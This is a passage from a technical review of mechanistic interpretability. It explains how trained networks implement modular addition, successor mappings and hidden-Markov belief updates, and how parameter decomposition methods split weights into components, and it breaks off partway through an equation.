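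The multiplication happens between these two ends, and part of it happens in attention. The equals sign pays almost no attention to itself, so a head gives some weight $A$ to $a$ and $1-A$ to $b$. If $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ are what the value-output path copies from the two positions, the head's output is

$$A\,v(a) + (1-A)\,v(b) = \tfrac12\big[v(a)+v(b)\big] + \big(A-\tfrac12\big)\big[v(a)-v(b)\big].$$

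In all four heads, $A-\tfrac12$ is close to a wave in $a$ minus the same wave in $b$. Since $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ are also made of waves, the last term contains products such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$. The query-key matrices supply one factor of these products, so they are part of the weights that compute $F$, whereas in an iteration head they only select the right input.

Only two of the heads multiply in this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns and nearly identical value-output paths, so the products cancel in the sum of their outputs, leaving $v(a)+v(b)$. The MLP therefore has to form the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42. Even within one small network, the split between attention and the MLP varies by frequency.

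The neurons are also organised by frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with products of waves at one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in activation, and the neuron's output weights use the same frequency. Replacing all 433 activations with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. The natural unit in this network is a frequency, with weights that run from the embedding to the unembedding. Automatic methods for splitting weights, covered in a later section, are designed to find units of this kind.

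In the first 1,400 epochs, the model fitted its training data, which was 30% of all pairs, by memorising it. The rotation circuit grew over the next 8,000 epochs, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes the change in the same way. So for thousands of epochs the model had two implementations of part of the same table, and where someone found the rule would have depended on when in training they examined the weights.

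### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the Clock and attribute its multiplication to attention. To see what a network does when attention can't multiply, they fixed the attention weights so that the head always treats $a$ and $b$ equally and passes on only a sum. The network still learned addition modulo 59, but by a different method, which they call the Pizza.

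The Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. In the example with $p=5$, the midpoint is $(-0.25, -0.769)$, which lies at 252°, halfway between 216° and 288°. Doubling this angle gives 504°, or 144° after a full turn, which is the position of 2. For some pairs, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the circle from half the sum, 180° away, but doubling turns that difference into a full turn. The scores are

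$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, here 0.809. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and gives little information about the answer, so the model needs other frequencies to compensate. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network's embeddings, accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles stayed at 100%.

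The MLP performs the doubling, and a description of individual neurons by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, makes it possible to follow by hand. In a simple version, each neuron has a preferred number $m$. Its input is $\cos(w(a-m)) + \cos(w(b-m))$, and its effect on the score of answer $c$ is its activation times $\cos(w(c-2m))$, so it favours the answer $2m$. Five such neurons are enough for $p=5$. For $a=3$ and $b=4$, they behave like this:

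| Preferred number $m$ | Input | Activation (relu) | Answer favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.618 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.309 | 1.309 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.309 | 1.309 | 3 |

The neuron that favours the right answer, 2, is inactive. The two active neurons favour 1 and 3, but each also gives some support to 2, which lies between them on the circle. The total for 2 is $1.309 \times (0.309+0.309) = 0.809$, compared with 0.25 for both 1 and 3, and −0.654 for 0 and 4. These scores match the Pizza formula exactly. Unlike the hand-built networks described earlier, where one neuron handled one entry of the transition table, this network has no single neuron that holds the entry for 3 and 4. The answer appears only when the output weights add the neurons' waves together.

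Some changes to the rule would still be easy to make in one place. For example, shifting every output wave by one position would relabel the answers so that the model computes $s+x+1$, without changing the embedding, attention or the neurons' input weights.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with settings between fixed and fully trainable attention. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the Pizza, while those with mostly trainable attention tended to learn the Clock. The boundary was fairly sharp and moved as the networks got wider. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses had a similarity of 99% in their main Pizza network and 33% in their main Clock network. Some networks appeared to use both methods at different frequencies. But only about a third of their one-layer transformers had embeddings that met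 their standard for circles, so neither method accounts for everything that networks learn on this task.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. For the neurons at one frequency, these inputs should lie on a circle under the Clock, because attention has already added the angles, and fill a disc of midpoints under the Pizza. They found the disc in both networks, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. McCracken and colleagues likewise treat all these solutions as versions of one general method, in which the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of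 the modulus.

This disagreement matters for locating the rule. If trainable attention also delivers little more than a sum, the MLP does nearly all the multiplying in both kinds of network. Nanda and colleagues' measurements fit that view at three of their five frequencies, where the products in attention cancel, but fit it less well at the other two, where a head multiplies. The similarity measure also suggests that trainable attention changes the computation in some way, even if the neurons' inputs look alike. On all of these accounts, the embedding and the output weights are part of the rule, because each neuron's input and output waves have to match.

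### Moving work to either end

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* extends this kind of reading to other rules, using one-layer transformers that compute modulo 97. The paper measures which waves make up the embedding and $W_{\text{out}}W_U$. Both contain a few frequencies for addition, but for multiplication they contain all frequencies about equally, mostly as cosines.

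Two rules that involve powers combine these patterns. For $a^2+b^2$, the embedding resembled the one for multiplication, and the output weights resembled those for addition. For powers of a sum, such as $(a+b)^2$, the embedding resembled the one for addition, and the output weights resembled those for multiplication.

A natural explanation is that squaring $a$ involves only one number, so the embedding can do it by placing $a$ at the angle for $a^2$, and the rest of the network only has to add. Modulo 5, the embedding would place 3 at the position of 4 (since $3^2=9$) and 4 at the position of 1 (since $4^2=16$). Adding 4 and 1 gives 0, which is correct because $9+16=25$. In $(a+b)^2$, the network has to add before it can square, so the squaring moves to the output weights, which must give the answer 4 a high score when the sum is 2 or 3, because both square to 4 modulo 5. A number and its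 negative have the same square and the same cosine, which would explain the preference for cosines. But these patterns are only indirect evidence of how the networks work, and the paper derives exact algorithms in only a few cases.

The rule $a^2+ab+b^2$ doesn't decompose as neatly as $(a+b)^2$. The model's embedding had no sparse pattern, and the model had to train on 80% of all pairs to generalise, compared with 30% for $(a+b)^2$.

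The multiplication result is also relevant to the polynomial rule $sx+1$. An earlier section described a hypothetical network that multiplies by adding exponents. A wave in the exponent, rewritten as a sum of waves in the number itself, spreads evenly over all frequencies. The trained embeddings have roughly this pattern, but the paper does not test whether they encode exponents, and other codes might produce a similar pattern.

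In one experiment, the researchers took a transformer that had learned subtraction, froze its attention and MLP weights, and trained a new embedding and unembedding on subtraction. The new model failed to learn it, even though the frozen weights had taken part in subtraction with their original embedding and unembedding. So when targeted training of some weights fails, the frozen ones may still hold a usable part of the rule in a code that training did not rediscover.

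### Successor heads in language models

Pretrained language models contain simpler rules for which item comes next in a familiar sequence, and researchers can partly read these rules from the weights. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2". Each rule depends only on the current item, so the network doesn't have to combine a state with a separate input.

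They traced a short path through the model:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

This formula uses column vectors, so it runs from right to left. The embedding of "Monday" goes through the first MLP, then the head's value-output path ($W_{OV}$), then the unembedding. The calculation skips all other layers. It also assumes that the head attends only to "Monday", so it covers what the head does with a token but not how the query-key matrices select that token.

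The successor score is the share of tokens for which this path ranks the next item above every other item in the same sequence. For "Monday", "Tuesday" has to beat the other days, but not words outside the sequence, such as "morning". Gould and colleagues used eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters, and called a head a successor head if it scored above one half. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, but not in every model (GPT-2 Large had none). In Pythia-1.4B, one head in the middle of the network scored eight times as high as the next best.

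The three parts of the path seem to do different jobs. A linear map could recover the original token from the first MLP's output for 97.4% of 1,000 new tokens, so the model still represents "Monday" as "Monday" at that point. To test whether the next item was already available there, Gould and colleagues used a trained readout that estimates the model's prediction from an early layer. The readout gave the successor less than 1% of the time and tended to complete common phrases instead, with "time" after "first" or "morning" after "Sunday". The step from one item to the next therefore happens mainly in the value-output path. But that path depends on the first MLP to put tokens into a form it can use, and on the unembedding to map its output to "Tuesday".

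The MLP represents items from different sequences in a partly shared form. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into a small number of active directions, and found directions that correspond to a number's last digit. One of them is present for "2", "32", "February" and "second". When they took the vector for "fifth", removed the direction for 5 and added the direction for 7, the head favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They mostly failed when the new digit was smaller. For example, changing the last digit of 35 to 3 made the head favour 43 over 33. Edits to days and letters did not work, so last digits are only part of the representation.

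To test whether Pythia-1.4B uses its successor head on ordinary text, the researchers ran the model on 128 random passages and replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average. Cases where the next token was the successor of one the head attended to made up 38.2% of the head's total benefit. The head also helped complete acronyms, predict larger numbers and copy earlier tokens, so editing its matrices to change the successor rule could disturb these other abilities. On all 64 prompts with numbered lists or similar sequences, removing this head's contribution lowered the right answer's score more than removing any other head's did. This is strong evidence that the head matters for such lists, but the comparison left out the MLPs, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer.

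### Different heads in different models

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (June 2026), Xu tested how three models with about a billion active parameters continue such sequences. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. Each of the 118 prompts listed five days, months, ordinal words or numbers, and the model had to give the next item.

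Xu looked for successor heads by their attention patterns, choosing the five heads in each model that attended most strongly to the latest item compared with the rest of the prompt. Xu then replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, Xu did the same to ten random sets of five other heads from the same layers. The changes below are in percentage points, and the control column gives the mean and standard deviation:

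| Model | Accuracy | Top head's attention to the latest item | Change without the selected heads | Change without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | 7% | −38 | −21 ± 30 |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | 98% | −81 | −58 ± 18 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | 95% | −2 | −21 ± 32 |

The models were about equally accurate, but their selected heads behaved very differently. Pythia's top head gave 91% of its attention to the previous token, and it qualified only because it gave even less to everything else. Removing OLMo's selected heads reduced accuracy to zero, but all five were in the first layer, where removing random heads also reduced accuracy greatly. Removing Pythia's selected heads lowered accuracy by an amount well within the range for random sets of heads, and OLMoE lost less accuracy without its selected heads than it did on average without random ones.

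Removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered OLMoE's performance by 58 points, compared with 28 for Pythia. Xu suggests that many skills in mixture-of-experts models may depend on such heads, but OLMoE was the only model of that type in the study.

These results are weak evidence about whether the three models have successor heads in Gould and colleagues' sense, because Xu did not calculate successor scores and many heads attend to the current token for unrelated reasons. The heads selected in OLMo can't be on Gould and colleagues' path, because they are in the first layer and can't read the output of that layer's MLP. A direct test would calculate every head's successor score from the weights, remove the highest-scoring heads, and compare the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. The previous-token heads may help a model detect a list of days or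 months, and a model could depend on them for that without using them to map one item to the next.

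## Transition rules of random processes

The rules so far give one next state for each old state and input. When a process is random, a model can only learn the probability of each next state. The experimenter knows these probabilities exactly and can look for them, or for numbers derived from them, in particular weights, which makes random processes useful for locating a rule.

### Updating a belief by hand

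In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. In a hidden Markov model, the observer can't see the state and has to infer it from the symbols the process produces. For example, suppose a machine is always in state A or B. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. It then prints the letter a or b, which matches its new state with probability 0.8.

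The transition matrix $T$ has a row for each old state and a column for each new one. It helps to split it by letter:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(a)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.02 \\ 0.08 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(b)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first entry of $T^{(a)}$, 0.72, is the probability that a machine in state A stays there (0.9) and prints an a (0.8). The two letter matrices add up to $T$.

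An observer's belief is a row vector $\eta$ that holds the probabilities of A and B. After the letter $z$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. An observer who knows nothing starts at $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the machine prints an a, then

$$(0.5,\, 0.5)\, T^{(a)} = (0.40,\, 0.10), \qquad \eta' = \frac{(0.40,\, 0.10)}{0.50} = (0.8,\, 0.2).$$

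A second a raises the probability of A to 0.919.

This update is a next-state function whose state is the belief and whose input is the letter. It is deterministic, even though the machine is random. Unlike parity, it has no finite table, because new letters keep producing new beliefs.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that transformers trained to predict the next symbol would represent these beliefs. They recovered the beliefs from the residual stream with a linear map. Researchers later investigated which weights compute them.

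### Adding up evidence in parallel

After several letters, the exact belief is the starting belief multiplied by one matrix per letter, with a single division at the end. A deep transformer could combine the matrices in pairs, as in the associative algorithm for reorderings, but a one-layer transformer can't. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes what a one-layer transformer does instead.

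One-layer transformers with a width of 64 were trained on Mess3, a family of hidden Markov models with three states and three symbols. A Mess3 process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and produces the new state's own symbol with probability $\alpha$.

On their account, the attention head treats each past symbol as separate evidence about the present state and adds up the evidence:

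$$r = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left( \frac{\pi\, T^{(z_s)}\, T^{\,d-s}}{\pi\, T^{(z_s)} \mathbf{1}} - \pi \right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any symbols, $d$ is the current position and $z_s$ is the symbol at position $s$. The fraction is what an observer would believe about the current state after seeing only $z_s$. Subtracting $\pi$ leaves the change due to that symbol. (The paper's main text normalises each row of the matrix separately, which for Mess3 only multiplies all the changes by the same constant.)

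In the two-state example, an a changes the probability of A by +0.3 and a b changes it by −0.3. Each later step multiplies the change by 0.8, because old evidence matters less once the machine has had a chance to switch. The factor is $0.9 - 0.1$, the second eigenvalue of $T$. For two letters, the probabilities of A are:

| Letters | Sum of separate changes | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 1.04 | 0.919 |
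| b, a | 0.5 − 0.24 + 0.3 = 0.56 | 0.584 |
| a, b | 0.5 + 0.24 − 0.3 = 0.44 | 0.416 |
| b, b | 0.5 − 0.24 − 0.3 = −0.04 | 0.081 |

The sum puts the four cases in the right order, but it can exceed 1 or fall below 0. It does not account for a second "a" being less informative when the observer already expects state A.

In the trained models, different weights supplied different parts of this calculation:

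- The value-output path gave each symbol a direction. The vectors it wrote for the three symbols pointed towards the corners of a triangle, one for each hidden state.
- The query-key matrices supplied the decay. The second eigenvalue in Mess3 is $1-3x$, and the attention to a symbol $n$ places back was close to proportional to $(1-3x)^n$, almost regardless of which symbols the sequence contained. With $x = 0.15$, each step back multiplied the weight by 0.55.
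- The MLP turned the sum into a close match for the exact belief by stretching some regions of the space and compressing others. In the two-letter example, it would have to move 1.04 down to 0.919 and 0.56 up to 0.584.

Part of the transition matrix is therefore visible in the attention pattern. Copying and parity can use the same iteration-head attention pattern, but in these models a different switching rate requires a different pattern.

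The strength of each piece of evidence depends on the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. For example, the attention weight from the second position to the first was much larger than the other weights between neighbouring positions, but the first value vector was correspondingly shorter.

The account also implied that models with one head would do worse when $x$ is greater than 1/3. In this range, the process is more likely to move to each of the other states than to stay where it is, so the eigenvalue is negative. A symbol from one step ago then counts against its own state, a symbol from two steps ago counts in favour, and so on. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this alternation. As predicted, models with one head did worse, while models with two heads learned value vectors that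 pointed in opposite directions. In the two-head models, the value-output paths carried the sign of the rule and the query-key matrices carried its size.

The predicted shapes matched the activations well when $\alpha$ was between 0.2 and 0.6, and less well outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain why the token embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the prediction. They describe the MLP only by the shapes that go in and come out, so studying its neurons might reveal a more specific division of work.

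Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found a similar arrangement in a one-layer, one-head transformer trained on a single three-state hidden Markov model, but they examined the output matrix. Attention collected recent symbols in a form that a linear probe could read. When the researchers expressed the best linear predictor from the last eight symbols in the model's own encoding, it was almost identical to the learned map from the residual stream to the logits. Part of the rule can therefore be read from the unembedding. However, the value-output path determines how strongly the residual stream encodes each symbol, so the two matrices set the final weighting together.

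### Rules in the weights and rules in the prompt

A model needs no attention if the state is visible and the rule never changes. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on a chain of 0s and 1s in which a 0 changed to a 1 with probability 0.2 and a 1 changed to a 0 with probability 0.3. The model learned the correct probabilities, and attention contributed only about 1% of the size of the vector leaving the attention block. The rule was therefore in the embedding, the MLP and the output weights.

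The output weights mattered more for a chain that switched from 0 to 1 with probability 0.5 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.8. When the model used the same vector for its embedding and its output, it often gave a 1 the probability 0.385, its overall frequency, regardless of the current token. With separate vectors, it learned the rule. This is probably because the residual connection makes the model more likely to repeat the current token when the vector is shared, whereas this chain tends to switch.

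In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) varied the transition rule by drawing $K$ random transition matrices, each for a chain with ten visible states, and generating every training sequence from one of them. The model could memorise the $K$ matrices and work out which one applied, or it could estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, which would also work for new chains.

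To estimate them, the model would count how often each state had followed the current one. If $n_\mu$ is the number of earlier occurrences of the current state $\mu$, and the state $\tau$ came next in $m_{\tau\mu}$ of them, the best estimate is

$$\hat P(\tau \mid \mu) = \frac{m_{\tau\mu} + 1}{n_\mu + 10}.$$

For example, if state 3 has occurred 20 times and state 5 followed it 7 times, the estimate is $8/30$, or about 0.27.

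The model had two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP. Gibson and colleagues removed one connection between blocks at a time, whereas ordinary ablation removes a block's output for every later block at once. To remove a connection, they replaced the earlier block's output with its average over 512 sequences for only one of the blocks that receives it. They treated each head's query, key and value inputs as separate destinations, and split the second head's output according to which earlier block had supplied the values. With these divisions, there were 23 connections.

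They scored each connection by how much removing it changed the predicted probabilities, and kept those that scored above a fixed threshold. They then removed all the other connections together and tested whether adding or dropping individual connections made a difference. This second stage can reveal connections that substitute for one another.

With 32 chains the model memorised, and with 1,024 it estimated the probabilities in context. The two circuits use the same blocks differently:

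| Part of the model | Rule estimated in context | Memorised rule |
|---|---|---|
| First head | Copies the previous state | Copies the previous state |
| First MLP | Encodes the pair of neighbouring states | Encodes the pair of neighbouring states |
| Second head's queries and keys | Find positions just after earlier occurrences of the current state | Spread attention over the whole sequence |
| Second head's values | Carry the states at those positions | Carry the pair codes, whose average identifies the chain |
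| Second MLP | Turns the average into a prediction | Combines the chain's identity with the current state |

In the first circuit, called an induction head, the weights contain a procedure for finding a transition matrix in the prompt rather than a particular matrix, so they don't need to change when the chain does. The query-key matrices do the matching.

In the second circuit, the transition probabilities are in the weights. Gibson and colleagues describe a calculation of this form:

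$$c = \operatorname{average}_{\,i \le n}\, \text{code}(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \text{prediction} = \text{lookup}(s_n, c).$$

Here $c$ is a summary that identifies the chain, $s_n$ is the current state, and the second MLP does the lookup. The pair code can't be just the sum of a vector for the old state and a vector for the new one, because the average would then depend only on how often each state occurred. For example, the repeating sequences 0101 and 0011 contain equal numbers of 0s and 1s but have different transitions. The first MLP provides the nonlinearity that the pair code needs.

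When the researchers replaced the second head's output with its output on a sequence from another chain, the model predicted using that chain's transition matrix. This supports the claim that the summary selects the rule and later weights apply it to the current state. Experiments on a simplified version of the circuit suggest that the second MLP applies the rule. Removing one of its hidden layers reduced the number of chains the network could usefully memorise by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the first MLP made almost no difference.

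The simple picture fitted less well when models memorised more chains. At 64 and 128 chains, models restricted to the circuit performed poorly, and recovering the original performance required restoring many more connections. Swapping the summary still worked, so these models seem to use the same general mechanism, but with more of the network involved. Like patching, this analysis can't separate the second MLP from the unembedding.

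As in the modular-addition network, the location of the rule can change during training. With fewer than about 94 chains, the models went straight to memorising. With more, they first learned to estimate the probabilities in context, then gradually switched to memorising if there were fewer than about 7,000 chains, by the researchers' estimate.

A prompt can also contain the rule itself. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained a nine-layer transformer on sequences that each began with an encoding of a new hidden Markov model's matrices. Its predictions were very close to the exact ones, with an average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is 0 when they match) of 0.00011. Such a model must learn the general belief update, $\eta T^{(z)}$ followed by division, and take the matrices from the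 prompt.

### Comparing with an untrained network

In most experiments on hidden states, researchers decode the states from a model's activations. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) tested whether decoded states that follow the right transition matrix show that the model has learned that matrix. The paper first appeared in May 2026, and a revised version added a comparison with untrained transformers.

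X used three hidden Markov models, each with four states and six symbols. They had the same transition matrix, but the symbols were less informative in the harder versions. The first state produced its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium version and 24% in the hard one. X trained five two-layer transformers on each version until their loss was within 0.02 of the best possible.

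The test for a transition matrix had four steps:

1. Record the residual stream at a fixed point in the network and sort the activations into four clusters.
2. Match each cluster to the hidden state it fits best.
3. On new sequences, count how often the activations move from each cluster to each other cluster.
4. Compare the resulting matrix with the true one, using the average KL divergence between their rows.

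The controls put other data through the same kind of analysis. One used transformers with the same design but no training, and another used a plain record of the last four symbols. Two more used shuffled or random state labels. These are the errors, where lower is better:

| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformers | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformers | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
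| Shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |

In the easy version, the trained models did much better than the shuffled and random labels, but untrained models did about as well. The small difference between trained and untrained models could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.32$). In the medium version, training reduced the error in all five pairs of models. In the hard version, the trained models did no better than random labels.

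An untrained network can do this well because its input already contains the structure. When most symbols reveal their hidden state, transitions between symbols resemble transitions between hidden states. Random weights still give different symbols different activations, so transitions between clusters of activations follow the same pattern. Zhong and Andreas's random transformers also show how much usable information layers with random weights preserve.

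The record of the last four symbols did worse than random labels, but this is probably a flaw in the clustering, because successive records overlap, which limits which cluster can come next. When X used linear regression to predict the exact belief instead, the same record did slightly better than the trained activations in the easy version and much better in the other two. The untrained activations were almost as good as the trained ones in all three. Accurate decoding was therefore not evidence that the models had learned to compute the belief.

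Even in the medium version, most of the apparent success did not come from training. Compared with shuffled labels, the error was 0.134 lower for trained models and 0.084 lower for untrained models, about 63% of the same improvement. Without the untrained control, the whole improvement would have looked like learned structure.

X also tested whether the clusters affected the output. Replacing an activation with one from a different cluster changed the predictions more than replacing it with one from the same cluster. The difference was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one. In another test, X replaced the activation with the centre of a chosen cluster and compared the prediction with the symbols that the corresponding state should produce:

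| Version | No replacement | Centre of the right cluster | Centre of a wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium versions, the model clearly uses the distinctions between clusters. However, these tests concern the step from a state to its symbols, not the step from one state to the next, so they can't make up for the missing training effect in the easy version. A second transition matrix gave the same decline from easy to hard, but X compared it only with shuffled and random labels.

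A gain over an untrained network still wouldn't show that the model applies the transition matrix to its previous belief. The one-layer models that Piotrowski and colleagues studied recompute the belief at each position from all the symbols so far. Their final activations are close to the exact beliefs, so the activations change from one position to the next as the rule requires, but no part of the network takes the old belief as an input. Showing that a model has a next-state function requires changing the old state and checking whether the new state changes accordingly, as Zhang and colleagues did with written states.

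A probe can also decode beliefs that don't affect a model's predictions. Dai and colleagues gave pretrained language models long sequences from hidden Markov models, without further training. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe could read the exact belief from the first three layers when the states changed slowly and the symbols were noisy. But replacing the whole residual vector at the current position in those layers with one from a sequence with a different belief did not move the prediction towards that belief, presumably because later layers could still read the original symbols from earlier positions. The same replacement in later layers did move the prediction towards the other belief.

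In OLMo-2-1B, a probe could also decode the belief easily, but even replacing the whole residual vector with the one from a second sequence failed to produce the prediction that the second sequence's belief implied. At the last layer, this replacement gives the model's own prediction for the second sequence, so failure there means that the model was not predicting from the exact belief.

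## Splitting weights into components that span several matrices

Most of the tests so far ablate, patch, reset or retrain a whole block or weight matrix. These tests can mislead when several matrices implement a function together. In the hypothetical network that divided the polynomial rule among three parts, ablating any one part would destroy the rule, so each would look essential. Yet retraining the MLP alone could install a new rule, which would make the MLP look like the only part that matters. Blocks and matrices are also too large as units, because the same MLP and unembedding may help compute many other functions, and removing them would disrupt those functions too.

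Parameter decomposition represents all the weights together as a sum of components. Each component can have entries in any matrix, so a rule that several matrices implement jointly could be a single component.

### Three aims and the first algorithm

There are infinitely many ways to write a set of weights as a sum. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses three criteria to choose among them: the components should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality), and each should involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity).

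A two-by-two matrix shows what each aim does. Suppose that a layer only ever receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and passes them on unchanged. Here are two ways to split its weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both are faithful. In the first split, one component handles each input and the other contributes nothing. In the second, the input (1, 0) needs both components, so minimality favours the first split. But leaving the matrix whole would also use just one component per input. Simplicity excludes that option, because the whole matrix has rank 2 and each component of the first split has rank 1. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to.)

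The method that Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), searches for such a split by gradient descent. Each component $P_c$ is a full set of weights with the same shape as the network. Every training step goes as follows:

1. Run the original network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. This estimate is the component's attribution.
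2. Keep only the components with the highest attributions, add them together, and run the network with those weights, $\kappa(x)$, in place of its own weights, $\theta^*$.
3. Adjust all the components to reduce three losses:

$$\text{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_c P_c\Big), \qquad D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big), \qquad \sum_{c} s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p.$$

The first loss is the squared error between the components' sum and the original weights. The second measures how much the output changes when only the selected components are present. In the third, $s_c(x)$ is 1 for a selected component and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of its matrix in layer $l$. With $p$ below 1, this loss pushes small singular values to zero, which lowers the rank. Spanning more matrices increases this loss, so a component will span several only if that shortens the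 description of the network.

### Rank-one pieces and random masks

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list three problems with APD, a method they all helped create. First, each component takes as much memory as the whole network. Second, the user has to choose the number of active components in advance, and the method recovers known answers only within a narrow range of settings. Third, APD uses gradient-based attributions, which are often poor estimates of what a component does.

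Their replacement, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), splits each matrix separately into pieces of rank one:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece measures its input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a piece takes 1,536 numbers, while the full matrix takes 589,824. A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns.

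SPD also replaces attributions with a direct question about ablation. A small trained network predicts the causal importance $g_c$ of each piece on each input, a number between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a mask,

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is random and lies between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays fully on. A piece with importance 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on. Training requires the masked network to give the same output as the original, and a penalty keeps the importance values low. A piece can therefore count as unimportant only if the output survives whatever the mask does to it.

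Random masks can detect important components that simple removal misses. Suppose one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removes all the supposedly unused components together could ignore the pair. Under random masks the two rarely cancel, so both count as important. Random masks also rule out a decomposition with one artificial component for every training example. Each component would reproduce its own example perfectly when used alone, but the output would be nonsense with the others partly switched on.

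Random sampling can still miss rare, damaging combinations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added masks optimized by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible, and called this version adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). VPD also penalizes one piece used half the time more than two pieces each used a quarter of the time, which discourages pieces that combine unrelated jobs.

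### Grouping pieces from different matrices

Each rank-one piece lies in a single matrix, so a shared function appears as several pieces that someone has to put back together. The SPD paper left this step implicit, because its authors already knew which pieces belonged together in the toy models they studied. The VPD paper gives an explicit method, which looks for the grouping with the lowest cost

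$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i).$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $r_i$ is the number of pieces in group $i$, and $s_i$ is the number of token positions at which any piece in the group is important. The first term accounts for naming the groups in use, and the second for describing their contents. The algorithm starts with each piece in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, choosing mostly among the merges that give the lowest total. It uses the groups it has when merging stops lowering the total.

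For two pieces that are important equally often, merging pays if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

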